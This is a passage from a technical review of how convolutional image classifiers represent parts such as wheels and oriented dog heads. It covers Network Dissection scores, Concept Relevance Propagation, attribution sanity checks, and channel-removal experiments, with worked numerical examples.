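| bicycle | 600 | 200 | 180 | 620 |
| lorry in shadow | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
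| clock | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Over the three images with wheels, the IoU is 420/1,280, or 0.33. Including the clock image lowers it to 420/1,430, or 0.29. Fong and Vedaldi's version sums only over images that contain the concept, so the channel's response to the clock doesn't lower its IoU.

The threshold also limits the maximum score. A mask covers only 0.5% of all positions, so if wheels covered 2% of the dataset, a channel that fired only on wheels could score at most 0.25. A channel with a low IoU may therefore still be a good detector, but the score gives little support for that. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) lists 17 units in GoogLeNet that Network Dissection labels as bus units, with scores between 0.06 and 0.11. Unit 494, the highest-scoring, was active for 99% of the bus pictures and 82% of the other pictures. Its precision, the share of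 its strong responses that came from buses, was 0.00. Unit 582 had a lower IoU, 0.08, but its precision was 0.58.

A label can also match a channel without capturing what is specific to it. One unit in block 3b of InceptionV1 scores as a cat detector, but it seems to detect whiskers oriented to the left. Suppose 100 photographs each contain a cat of 6,000 pixels, and half of the cats have whiskers pointing left and half have whiskers pointing right. A perfect detector of left-pointing whiskers might mark 300 pixels in each of 50 photographs. Its IoU with "cat" is then 15,000/600,000, or 0.025. If no other label has a higher IoU, the detector is labelled "cat". A perfect detector of right-pointing whiskers would get the same label and the same score.

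For any oriented part, the method gives mirrored channels the same name unless the labels specify a direction. A detector that ignores direction may score higher than either channel because it covers more of the labelled region. Comparing each channel's responses to a photograph and its mirror image would show which direction it responds to more strongly, without new labels.

### One channel or several

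The tests so far examine channels one at a time or add up their detections. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, argued that the network represents a part through the pattern of activity across a whole layer. They used VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and cropped photographs of six kinds of vehicle. They treated the activations of all the channels at each position in a layer as a vector, scaled the vectors to the same length, and grouped similar ones with K-means++, a clustering method that doesn't use labels. For cars, this produced 176 clusters in the fourth pooling layer, and the image patches in a cluster often showed the same part.

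For each labelled point on a vehicle, they then compared the best cluster with the best single filter and with a linear classifier trained on the labels, which gives a rough upper limit on performance. A detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to the labelled point, for example within 56 pixels.

| Labelled point | Single filter (AP) | Cluster (AP) | Trained with labels (AP) |
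|---|---|---|---|
| car wheel | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| bus wheel | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| bicycle wheel | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| motorbike wheel | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| car headlight | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| aeroplane nose | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| car, mean of 7 points | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Clusters usually scored higher than single filters, though not for the aeroplane's nose. On wheels, a single filter achieved between 78% and 89% of the upper limit, so the evidence against the single-channel reading is weakest for the part its supporters mention most often. The gap was wider on a second dataset, which Wang and colleagues made with denser labels. It had labels for 35 car parts, and the mean scores for these were 0.36 for single filters and 0.53 for clusters.

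The clusters have one advantage in this comparison, because Wang and colleagues built them separately for each class, from photographs of that class, whereas a filter has to serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Scaling the lists was also essential. Without it, the mean for cars fell to 0.35, slightly below that of the single filters. Wang and colleagues infer that the information about parts lies in how active the channels are relative to one another, rather than in how active they are overall.

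These APs also depend heavily on the rule for a correct detection. A single filter in VGG-16 scored 86% on car wheels, while the best combination of filters in AlexNet scored about 39% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different rules as well as different networks and photographs. Wang and colleagues resized the crops to 224 pixels on the shorter side, so a detection could be a quarter of that length from the wheel's centre and still count. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required a box of roughly the right size in the right place.

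Wang and colleagues' experiments provide more evidence about orientation than the other labelled tests do. Their own labels include the direction of some parts, such as an aeroplane's nose pointing right or a wing tip pointing left, because they had noticed that a part's appearance changes with viewpoint. They also divided the test photographs of cars into five viewpoints and scored each labelled point at its best viewpoint. The mean score rose from 0.38 to 0.58 for single filters and from 0.45 to 0.67 for clusters. They take this as a sign that the network's representation is not invariant to viewpoint. Some of the rise is automatic, because taking the best of five scores raises any noisy measurement, and side views exclude most of the headlights and windscreens that could cause false detections. For wheels, the single-filter score rose only from 0.86 to 0.96, partly because there was less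 room to improve.

Fong and Vedaldi tested combinations of channels on a much wider range of concepts, 682 from Broden. For each concept, they learned one weight per channel, added up the weighted masks and compared the result with the labelled region on images they had not used for learning. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the combination matched or beat the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts, and for 88.1% when the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept. In networks trained with labels, combining channels made the average score two to four times as high.

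A combination of channels should rarely do worse than a single channel, because it can give that channel a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The size of the advantage is therefore more informative than how often it occurs. Fong and Vedaldi attributed most of the failures to very small objects and to concepts with few examples, where the weights overfitted the training images. They also found that parts needed fewer channels than many other concepts. In the segmentation test, parts did best with the 8 channels that had the largest weights, objects with 16 and colours with 128.

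The evidence supports a view between one channel per part and a pattern spread evenly over the whole layer. A part can depend on several channels, but on some much more than others. For over 80% of concepts in the last layer, the channels that matched a concept well by themselves tended to get larger positive weights in the combination.

The label given to a combination of channels can also be misleading. Fong and Vedaldi compared the learned weights for different concepts, using a similarity score that is 1 when the weights point in the same direction. The weights for "wheel" were very similar to those for "bicycle" (0.86) and less similar to those for "motorbike" (0.66). Either the network's wheel channels also distinguish bicycles, or the combination had partly learned to find bicycles because they surround so many of the labelled wheels. The researchers also trained these weights to find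 wheels, while the network's later layers have their own weights and may combine the same channels quite differently.

### How a car detector uses wheels

InceptionV1 uses wheels as evidence for cars. Unit 4c:447, the car detector from the first section, receives input from units in layer 4b that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

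A simplified version with three rows shows what this arrangement does. The weights here are invented, and the bias is −2.

| Row | Windows | Car body | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bottom | −1 | 0 | 2 |

If each input unit outputs 1 where its part is present, an upright car gives 2 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 3. An upside-down car has the same parts but gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. A bicycle has only the wheels and gives 0. A car in long grass that hides its wheels gives 1, so the unit still fires, but weakly.

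The wheel unit in this example does not need to encode which way up the car is. A plain wheel seen from the side looks much the same after any rotation, so the unit's orientation tuning curve could be almost flat. The direction enters one layer later, through the positions of the weights between 4b and 4c. "A wheel under a car" is better described as a pattern in those weights than as something any single wheel channel encodes, so a test that scores the wheel channel against a "wheel" label would miss it completely.

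As with the curve detectors, the outgoing weights do not measure how much removing the wheel unit would lower a class score, such as "sports car". An upside-down photograph of a car would help test the account, since 4c:447 should respond to it much less even though the wheel and window units still fire.

Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. They call this superposition. A labelled-part test would probably give these units a dog label and miss their role in recognising cars. Superposition also complicates removal experiments, because setting one of these "dog" units to zero could lower the network's score for cars.

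### Rims and bases

Wheels are unusually well suited to study because they are round, people label them often, and they help to identify vehicles. Rims and bases are more obscure, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best example of a rim unit is 4a:406, which appears to detect upward-facing curves but, *Curve Detectors* reports, fires on the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Geometry helps explain why a rim unit can be mistaken for a curve detector. A circular rim seen from an angle e above the horizontal appears as an ellipse whose half-height is sin e times its half-width. At 30 degrees, a rim with a half-width of 60 pixels has a half-height of 30, so its radius of curvature is 60²/30 = 120 pixels at the near and far edges and 30²/60 = 15 pixels at the two sides. The rim therefore consists of two shallow arcs joined by tight bends. A shallow arc alone looks like the stimulus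 for a curve detector, so it might activate 4a:406 moderately well even if the unit responds mainly to the whole tilted rim.

Photographs were necessary to see the difference because the drawn curves in the earlier experiments varied in orientation and radius, neither of which turns an arc into an ellipse. Drawings of complete ellipses, with each edge removed in turn, could show whether the unit needs the whole rim or only its near edge. They would also show whether the unit needs the rest of the cup, since a unit that detects crockery might not respond to an ellipse without a handle or sides.

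Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators named some parts that have no PASCAL-Part label, including the rim of a motorbike wheel and the rim of a plant pot. The researchers suggest that many of the unlabelled parts emerged because of their distinctive shapes, such as the circle of the motorbike rim. However, the annotators based these names on the ten crops that activated each filter most strongly, and neither rim has an AP because the dataset has no outlines for it.

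The evidence for bases is weak. The annotators also named the base of a bottle, again from ten crops. Most bottles stand upright, so the base lies along the bottom of the crop, where a filter for any lower edge, or for the line where an object meets a table, would also respond. The filter that responded to car wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws may encode bases, because all three are what the object stands on. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention a possible common stimulus that people do not recognise, but did not test for one. In the silhouette experiment, unit Conv3-156 of AlexNet preferred the lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws, which could also be a general response to lower edges.

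The best combinations of AlexNet filters detected labelled feet poorly, with an AP of 2.6% for people's feet and 3.4% for cats' paws, although small parts are hard to detect and the boxes had to fit closely. None of the candidates for a base channel has been tested in the ways the curve detectors were, such as by rotating the object, drawing the part by itself or tracing the weights. Turning a bottle upside down would be a simple first test, because a filter for the base should still respond to it at the top of the image, while a filter for lower edges should not.

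## Tracing a prediction to single channels with Concept Relevance Propagation

A label such as "wheel" describes what a channel tends to fire on, and removing the channel shows how much a class depends on it on average, but neither shows which channels contributed to a particular prediction or where in the photograph each one contributed. An attribution method can show both if it works back through the network and scores every unit along the way. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in 2015. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extended it to single channels.

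### From the class score back to the pixels

LRP starts from the network's output for one class and treats that number as the relevance of the class unit. Each unit then passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, measured as activation times weight, as for the curve detectors. If z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, the input's share of the relevance R_j is

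R_{i←j} = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

An input's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it. ReLUs pass relevance down unchanged.

Suppose three pixels with brightness 1, 2 and 1 feed two channels, A and B, which feed a class score. There are no biases.

```
A     = 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 4
B     = 0×1 + 2×2 − 2×1 = 2
score = 2×A + 1×B       = 10
```

A contributed 8 of the 10 and B contributed 2, so their relevances are 8 and 2. Half of A's value came from pixel 1 and half from pixel 2, so each pixel receives 4 from A. B's value of 2 is the sum of +4 from pixel 2 and −2 from pixel 3, so pixel 2 receives (4/2) × 2 = 4 from B and pixel 3 receives (−2/2) × 2 = −2.

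| Pixel | Brightness | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Full heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The negative value means that pixel 3 counted against the class. Each step only divides up the relevance it receives, so the total is 10 at every layer. This property, called conservation, makes it possible to compare channels within a layer.

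### Restricting the backward pass to one channel

The full heatmap gives pixel 2 a relevance of 8 but does not show that the network used this pixel in two different ways. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) separates them. When the backward pass reaches the chosen layer, the method sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero and then continues down to the pixels as before:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · m_j · R_j

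where m_j is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for the rest of that layer. Keeping only A produces the "through A" column of the table. In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps the channel's relevance at every position, so the result is a heatmap of the photograph, and its total is the channel's contribution to the prediction.

In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, the ordinary heatmap for "dog" is brightest at the eye. The heatmaps for single channels show that a fur channel contributed more in total than an eye channel did, but its relevance is spread thinly over the coat, while the eye channel's is concentrated on a few pixels.

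A heatmap for a channel and a class shows where the channel contributed to that class, which may be only some of the places where it was active. To see everywhere it was active, the researchers start the backward pass from the channel's own activations instead of the class score. An inactive channel always has zero relevance, so CRP misses evidence from absent features, such as the missing snouts in pictures of setters.

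Channels that might look redundant from their activation maps alone can contribute quite differently to a prediction. In a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation, channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 of the last convolutional layer all fire on buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, channels 7 and 94, which respond most strongly to round buttons, had positive relevance, while channel 357, which responds most strongly to the layout of a computer keyboard, had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. Channel 446 contributed little to either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

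### Example images chosen by activation or by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues also use the same scores to choose dataset examples for a channel. They rank images by the channel's relevance to the prediction rather than by its activation, and call this relevance maximisation.

The two rankings can differ because another channel may cancel a strong activation at a later unit. Suppose a later unit weights channel X by 1 and channel Y by −1. An image with X = 9 and Y = 10 does not activate this unit, so X receives no relevance through it. An image with X = 4 and Y = 1 does activate it, so X receives relevance even though its activation is less than half as strong. In one channel of a ResNet (a network with shortcut connections between layers), the correlation between its units' average activation and average relevance was only 0.11.

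Ranking images also requires reducing each channel's map of values to a single number, usually the sum or the maximum. For channel 323 of features.28 (PyTorch's name for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16), ranking by summed activation selected sea scenes, but ranking by maximum activation selected mostly dogs' legs with long fur. Both relevance rankings selected sea scenes. The researchers think the activation rankings differ because the channel responds to water texture, which usually covers a large area. For example, if a sea scene had an activation of 2 at 50 positions and a dog's leg had an activation of 9 at three positions, the sea scene would rank higher by sum (100 versus 27) and the leg would rank higher by maximum (9 versus 2).

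| VGG-16 channel | Images with the highest activation | Images with the highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 323, features.28 | sea scenes (sum); dogs' legs (maximum) | sea scenes |
| 126, features.26 | round orange shapes (sum); bow ties and neckties (maximum) | bow ties and neckties |
| 265, features.28 | vans (maximum) | electricity masts and ships' ropes |
| 245, features.28 | dogs with bright fur (maximum) | piano and xylophone keys |
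| 350, features.26 | brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes (sum) | alligators, crocodiles and limousines |

Channel 350 can activate strongly without contributing much to the prediction. In the ambulance picture that activated it most, the channel ranked 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the total absolute relevance. In the alligator picture where it was most relevant, it ranked second, with 5.1%.

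Achtibat and colleagues tested how much the choice between sum and maximum matters by selecting the top 8 and top 32 images for every channel in VGG-16's convolutional layers. The sets chosen by sum and by maximum overlapped more when images were ranked by relevance than by activation, so relevance is the more stable criterion. When they used the sum for both, the overlap between the activation and relevance sets was below 0.3. The comparison is not very informative for early layers, where most oriented edge and line channels are. Almost every photograph contains a suitable line somewhere, so two rankings can pick entirely different images of the same pattern.

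Relevance examples, though stable, show only what the network uses a channel for, and activation examples are needed to find the other stimuli it responds to. Relevance grows with the class score, so the ranking favours images that the network classified confidently and leaves out images where the channel fired without helping. The sea scenes may look consistent partly because the classes that use channel 323 are all marine. The dogs' legs also activated it, which is evidence that it does not respond only to water. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of example, although they warn that extreme activations can be misleading.

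### Channels for lines and for parts in one direction

Several of the channels respond to lines, but few of their names include a direction. For a photograph of a hedge maze, four of the five most relevant channels in features.21 had examples with stripes and parallel lines, and their heatmaps followed the paths. In a ResNet, the most relevant channels at a stork's wing included one for parallel lines, as did those at a tabby cat's whiskers.

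The images that most strongly activate channel 361 of features.30, in the VGG-16 with batch normalisation, contain thin white lines, such as spiders' webs and whiskers. The images in which the channel is most relevant to the prediction mostly contain white lettering. The network had learned to use watermarks, which appear on ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles, can openers and several other classes. It also used the channel for real whiskers in pictures of pumas. "Thin white lines" is therefore a reasonable description of what activates the channel, but it does not indicate that the channel helps to recognise safes.

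The clearest oriented case is a channel that the researchers named "wood (horizontal)". They found it by tracing relevance down from channel 102 of features.28, which seems to respond to animals on branches. In a photograph of a bee-eater, part of that channel's relevance went to channels for feathers and part to channels for the branch, including the one for horizontal wood. The same technique could show whether a dog-head channel's relevance goes to a left-facing or a right-facing snout channel in a given photograph.

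The name "horizontal" comes from looking at example images. Because birds usually perch on roughly horizontal branches, a channel for bark in any orientation could have the same examples. Such names can be imprecise, as with one channel in a small network trained on pictures of clothing. In one place, Achtibat and colleagues describe it as detecting "thin vertical lines", and in another as detecting thin lines and curves. The network uses it for vertical trouser legs and for bag handles, which often aren't vertical.

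In the same network, one channel was relevant on the left sleeve of a pullover and two others on its right side. This doesn't necessarily mean that each channel responds only to parts on one side, because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position. The left-sleeve channel may activate on both sleeves but contribute to the prediction only on the left, because fully connected layers give each position its own weights. Starting the backward pass from the channel's activations would show whether it responds to both sleeves.

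The researchers did not rotate or mirror any of these images. A tuning curve for relevance would be easy to measure, but it would need care because relevance depends on the class score. Turning the bee-eater photograph upside down would probably lower that score, and every channel's relevance would tend to fall with it, even if the channel's response did not change. For a similar problem, Achtibat and colleagues suggest dividing each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer. A researcher could plot the corrected value beside the channel's activation at each angle.

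### Checks on the scores

If relevance measures how much a prediction depends on a channel, removing the most relevant channels should damage the prediction quickly. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on 250 randomly drawn images that VGG-16 classified with over 50% confidence, setting the channels of features.28 to zero one after another. When they started with the most relevant channels, they had to remove an average of 14 of the 512 to lower the confidence by 85%, and 20 to lower it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant, they could remove all but the last few before the confidence collapsed.

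Some of this contrast follows from the design of the test. The least relevant channels include those with negative relevance, which count as evidence against the class, so removing them first usually raises the confidence. The experiment also compares the ranking only with its own reverse, so it shows that relevance identifies important channels, but not that it does so better than activation or a gradient would.

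The researchers also tested whether CRP helps people judge what affected a prediction. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs. In the first network's training data, only 30 classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to use the border as a clue. In the second's, every class had the border, so it didn't help tell classes apart. Cropping the border out of the test images lowered the class output by 31% on average for the first network and by 0.3% for the second. The 125 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each saw 14 explanations from a single method and judged whether the border had affected the prediction, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

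| Method | Accuracy | Participants' confidence | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with relevance examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants who saw CRP explanations were much more accurate, although they rated these explanations the least clear. However, the comparison gave CRP a large advantage, because the four other methods provided one heatmap each, while CRP showed four channels with heatmaps, example images and a suggested name for each. A captioning program wrote the names, and the researchers edited them where necessary. A name that mentioned a border could have revealed the answer, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from separating the channels. The study also concerned a border, which is much easier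 to recognise than the direction of a shape part.

### SemanticLens

Looking at example images for hundreds of channels takes a lot of time. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated the step with a second model, such as CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors that can be compared. For each channel, SemanticLens takes the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop away the irrelevant parts. It then averages the vectors of the crops:

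v_k = (1/n) Σ F(x)

where F(x) is the second model's vector for crop x, and n = 30 was enough for a stable average on ImageNet. A user can then type "wheel" and find the channels whose vectors are most similar to the vector for that word. CRP also scores how much each of those channels contributed to a given prediction.

Although many of the same researchers had proposed choosing examples by relevance, SemanticLens chooses them by activation and uses relevance only for cropping and scoring. This separates what a channel responds to from how the network uses it.

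For oriented parts, the result depends on whether the second model distinguishes directions. If it gives a picture and its mirror image nearly the same vector, a channel for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads will get the same description, as they would in Network Dissection. Averaging is also a problem for a channel that responds to two unrelated stimuli, since the average may lie between them and match neither. Dreyer and colleagues include a measure of polysemanticity that could help find such channels.

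### The choice of propagation rule

The basic rule is unstable when a unit's contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Researchers have therefore proposed variants, and Achtibat and colleagues use three of them in different parts of VGG-16:

- **In the fully connected layers,** the epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator.
- **In the convolutional layers after the first,** the z-plus rule counts only positive contributions.
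- **In the first convolutional layer,** the flat rule gives every connected input an equal share, whatever its weight or value.

The choice of rule can change the explanation substantially. In the three-pixel example, the z-plus rule gives relevances of 4, 6 and 0 instead of 4, 8 and −2, so pixel 3 no longer seems to count against the class. The flat rule gives each pixel 3.3. Achtibat and colleagues defend the combination because the epsilon rule alone produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks, but they acknowledge that choosing a rule is a burden on the user.

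A channel's relevance depends only on the rules used above it. Only pooling and fully connected layers lie between features.28 and the class score, so the z-plus and flat rules do not affect the scores of channels in features.28, but they do affect the heatmaps below it and the scores of channels in earlier layers. The choice of rule matters for units like InceptionV1's curve detectors, which depend on inhibition from opposing curves, because the z-plus rule would give the inhibiting units no share of a curve detector's relevance, however strongly they fired.

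### Sanity checks

Another objection is that some attribution maps hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network learned should change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed this test. Both modify the backward pass, as LRP does.

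*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019) attributes many such failures to convergence, in which maps that start from different outputs become more alike as relevance moves back through the layers. Rules that pass on only positive shares can cause this. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit below it and 30% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the left unit is split between left and right 70 to 30 after one layer, 58 to 42 after two, and 53 to 47 after three. Relevance that starts on the right is split 47 to 53 after three layers, which is almost the same result.

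This objection applies much more to CRP's heatmaps than to its channel scores in features.28. Relevance passes through twelve layers with the z-plus rule to produce a heatmap, but through none to produce the scores. Convolution keeps relevance near where it started, so a heatmap can still roughly locate a channel's contribution. Its fine detail is less trustworthy, and two channels that contributed at the same place may have similar heatmaps even if one responds to an edge and the other to fur.

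Some papers have responded to the sanity checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When a picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that many maps barely change, but interprets them as showing the input information that the network used rather than a score for each input. On that reading, a CRP heatmap could show which pixels a channel used, but its brightness would not measure how much each one mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers don't state, including changes to the backward pass, though Achtibat and colleagues do state their rules.

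### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output relative to a baseline, and linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. In a sufficiently rich class of models, such a method can give a feature the same attribution in two models even though raising the feature raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which of the two models they have.

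The theorem does not apply directly to LRP, because it assumes that an attribution depends only on the function a model computes. LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function in different ways, but it still has the same weakness. Suppose a second network has the same channels A and B, but A's effect stops growing above 4, so that the score is 2 × min(A, 4) + B, which ReLUs can compute. With A = 4 and B = 2, both networks score 10 and A has a relevance of 8 in both. Setting A to zero lowers both scores to 2, but raising A to 5 adds 2 to the first network's score and nothing to the second's. A wheel channel's relevance can therefore match the effect of removing the channel without showing whether a clearer wheel would raise the score.

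Channels are often correlated, which causes a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being many equally good models that disagree about which feature matters. The result is a bigger problem for a general claim, such as that classifiers rely on wheels more than on windows, than for a claim about one channel in one trained network.

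*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups instead. CRP can do this by keeping several channels in the mask. But a group containing both left-facing and right-facing head channels would get a single score, which would not distinguish the two directions.

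## What happens to predictions when oriented channels are removed

Relevance scores estimate how much a prediction depends on a channel, but removing the channel shows what the network does without it. The most promising oriented channels to test this way are the InceptionV1 units that detect dog heads facing left or right. ImageNet has about a hundred dog breeds, so the network has many units for detecting dogs. Experimenters can easily judge which way a head is facing and can reverse its direction by mirroring the photograph.

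### The dog-head circuit

Olah and colleagues traced this circuit through four layers of InceptionV1. Across three of them, the network maintains two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The paths inhibit each other at each step, then join in units that respond to a head facing either way.

The arrangement of the weights also depends on direction. For example, a unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. The researchers were surprised that training produced this design, because the network could instead have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

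In a simplified version, L1 and R1 are the activations of early units for left-facing and right-facing heads. The next layer computes L2 = ReLU(L1 − R1) and R2 = ReLU(R1 − L1), and the final unit adds L2 and R2.

| Photograph | L1 | R1 | L2 | R2 | Final unit | Final unit without R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head facing right | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| head facing left | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
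| strong evidence for both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing R1 eliminates both the right path's signal and R1's inhibition of the left path, so the final unit's response to right-facing heads falls from 3 to 1, while its response to left-facing heads rises from 3 to 4. The third row shows why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to an exclusive or, which is true when either input is true but not both. In InceptionV1, parts of the head also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that bypass both paths, so removing one unit might do less damage than in this example.

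In a 2020 talk at the computer vision conference CVPR, Olah claimed that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes animals facing right to be misclassified. He offered this as evidence that his team was not fooling itself about circuits. It is the right kind of evidence because it links a channel for one direction to a change in predictions. However, the slide's text does not identify the unit or give the number of photographs, the error rate or the result for animals facing left. Olah and colleagues planned a later article to test the circuit by editing its weights.

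The result for left-facing animals matters most, because without it a general loss of accuracy could explain the errors. A fuller test would remove the left-facing and right-facing units in turn, and each time run every photograph and its mirror image through the network, since mirroring preserves the breed, lighting and background. If the units do what Olah and colleagues describe, removing the other unit should shift the errors to animals facing the other way.

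### Losses that averages hide

Systematic removal experiments have mostly examined a different property, called class selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other classes. A channel that fires on only one class scores 1, and a channel with the same mean for every class scores 0.

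Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time from several networks and compared each channel's selectivity with the damage its removal caused. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing more selective channels did less damage, with a correlation of −0.43. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units, or optimising images to activate them, could be misleading.

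This conclusion does not extend directly to oriented channels. Suppose half the photographs of each breed show the dog facing left and half show it facing right. One unit outputs 10 for left-facing heads and 0 for right-facing ones, and another outputs 5 for both. Both units average 5 for every breed, so the index gives them the same score, although only the first encodes direction. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or parts.

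In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals but measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained on the 365 kinds of scene in the Places dataset, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

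These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

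Zhou and colleagues also removed a wheel unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Predictions worsened most for three classes in which wheels are an important part. This is close to what we would expect if the unit encoded wheels. But the researchers judged the match between the unit and the damaged classes by eye and did not test whether the wheel's position or direction mattered.

Choosing the largest of 365 drops also exaggerates the effect, because some classes will lose several correct classifications by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations into random combinations of units, removed one combination at a time and rotated the rest back. The largest class drops were smaller for the random combinations than for the original units, even though both measurements used a maximum. Individual units therefore carry more class-specific information than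 arbitrary mixtures. Specialisation depends on training, though. When the researchers trained the layer with dropout, which randomly switches off channels, the largest drops became much smaller.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked units by importance on training photographs, then measured the damage from removing them on other photographs. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For "ski resort", the four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

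| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way score understates the damage. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four channels lowers that share to 28%, and removing 20 lowers it to 7%. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

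The channels that best matched a human concept were also important to more classes, which fits the idea that the network reuses them as parts of many scenes. But the last layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object and only 22 kinds of part, and the labels did not include direction. The dependence of ski resort predictions on snow and tree channels is therefore weak evidence about whether a classifier needs oriented contours.

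Averaging can hide the importance of an oriented channel even more than that of a bed unit. Suppose that removing a right-facing head unit lowers accuracy by 40 points on right-facing photographs of one breed and changes nothing else. If half of the breed's photographs face right, its accuracy falls by 20 points, and the average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes falls by 0.02 points. Any improvement on left-facing photographs, like the one in the simplified circuit, would hide the loss further. An experimenter therefore has to divide the photographs by direction as well as by class.

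### Whether a network needs selective units

A removal experiment shows how a finished network copes without a unit that its other weights have adapted to. It cannot show whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this second question by changing the training objective. They trained networks to minimise

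loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity)

where the mean is first taken over the channels in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

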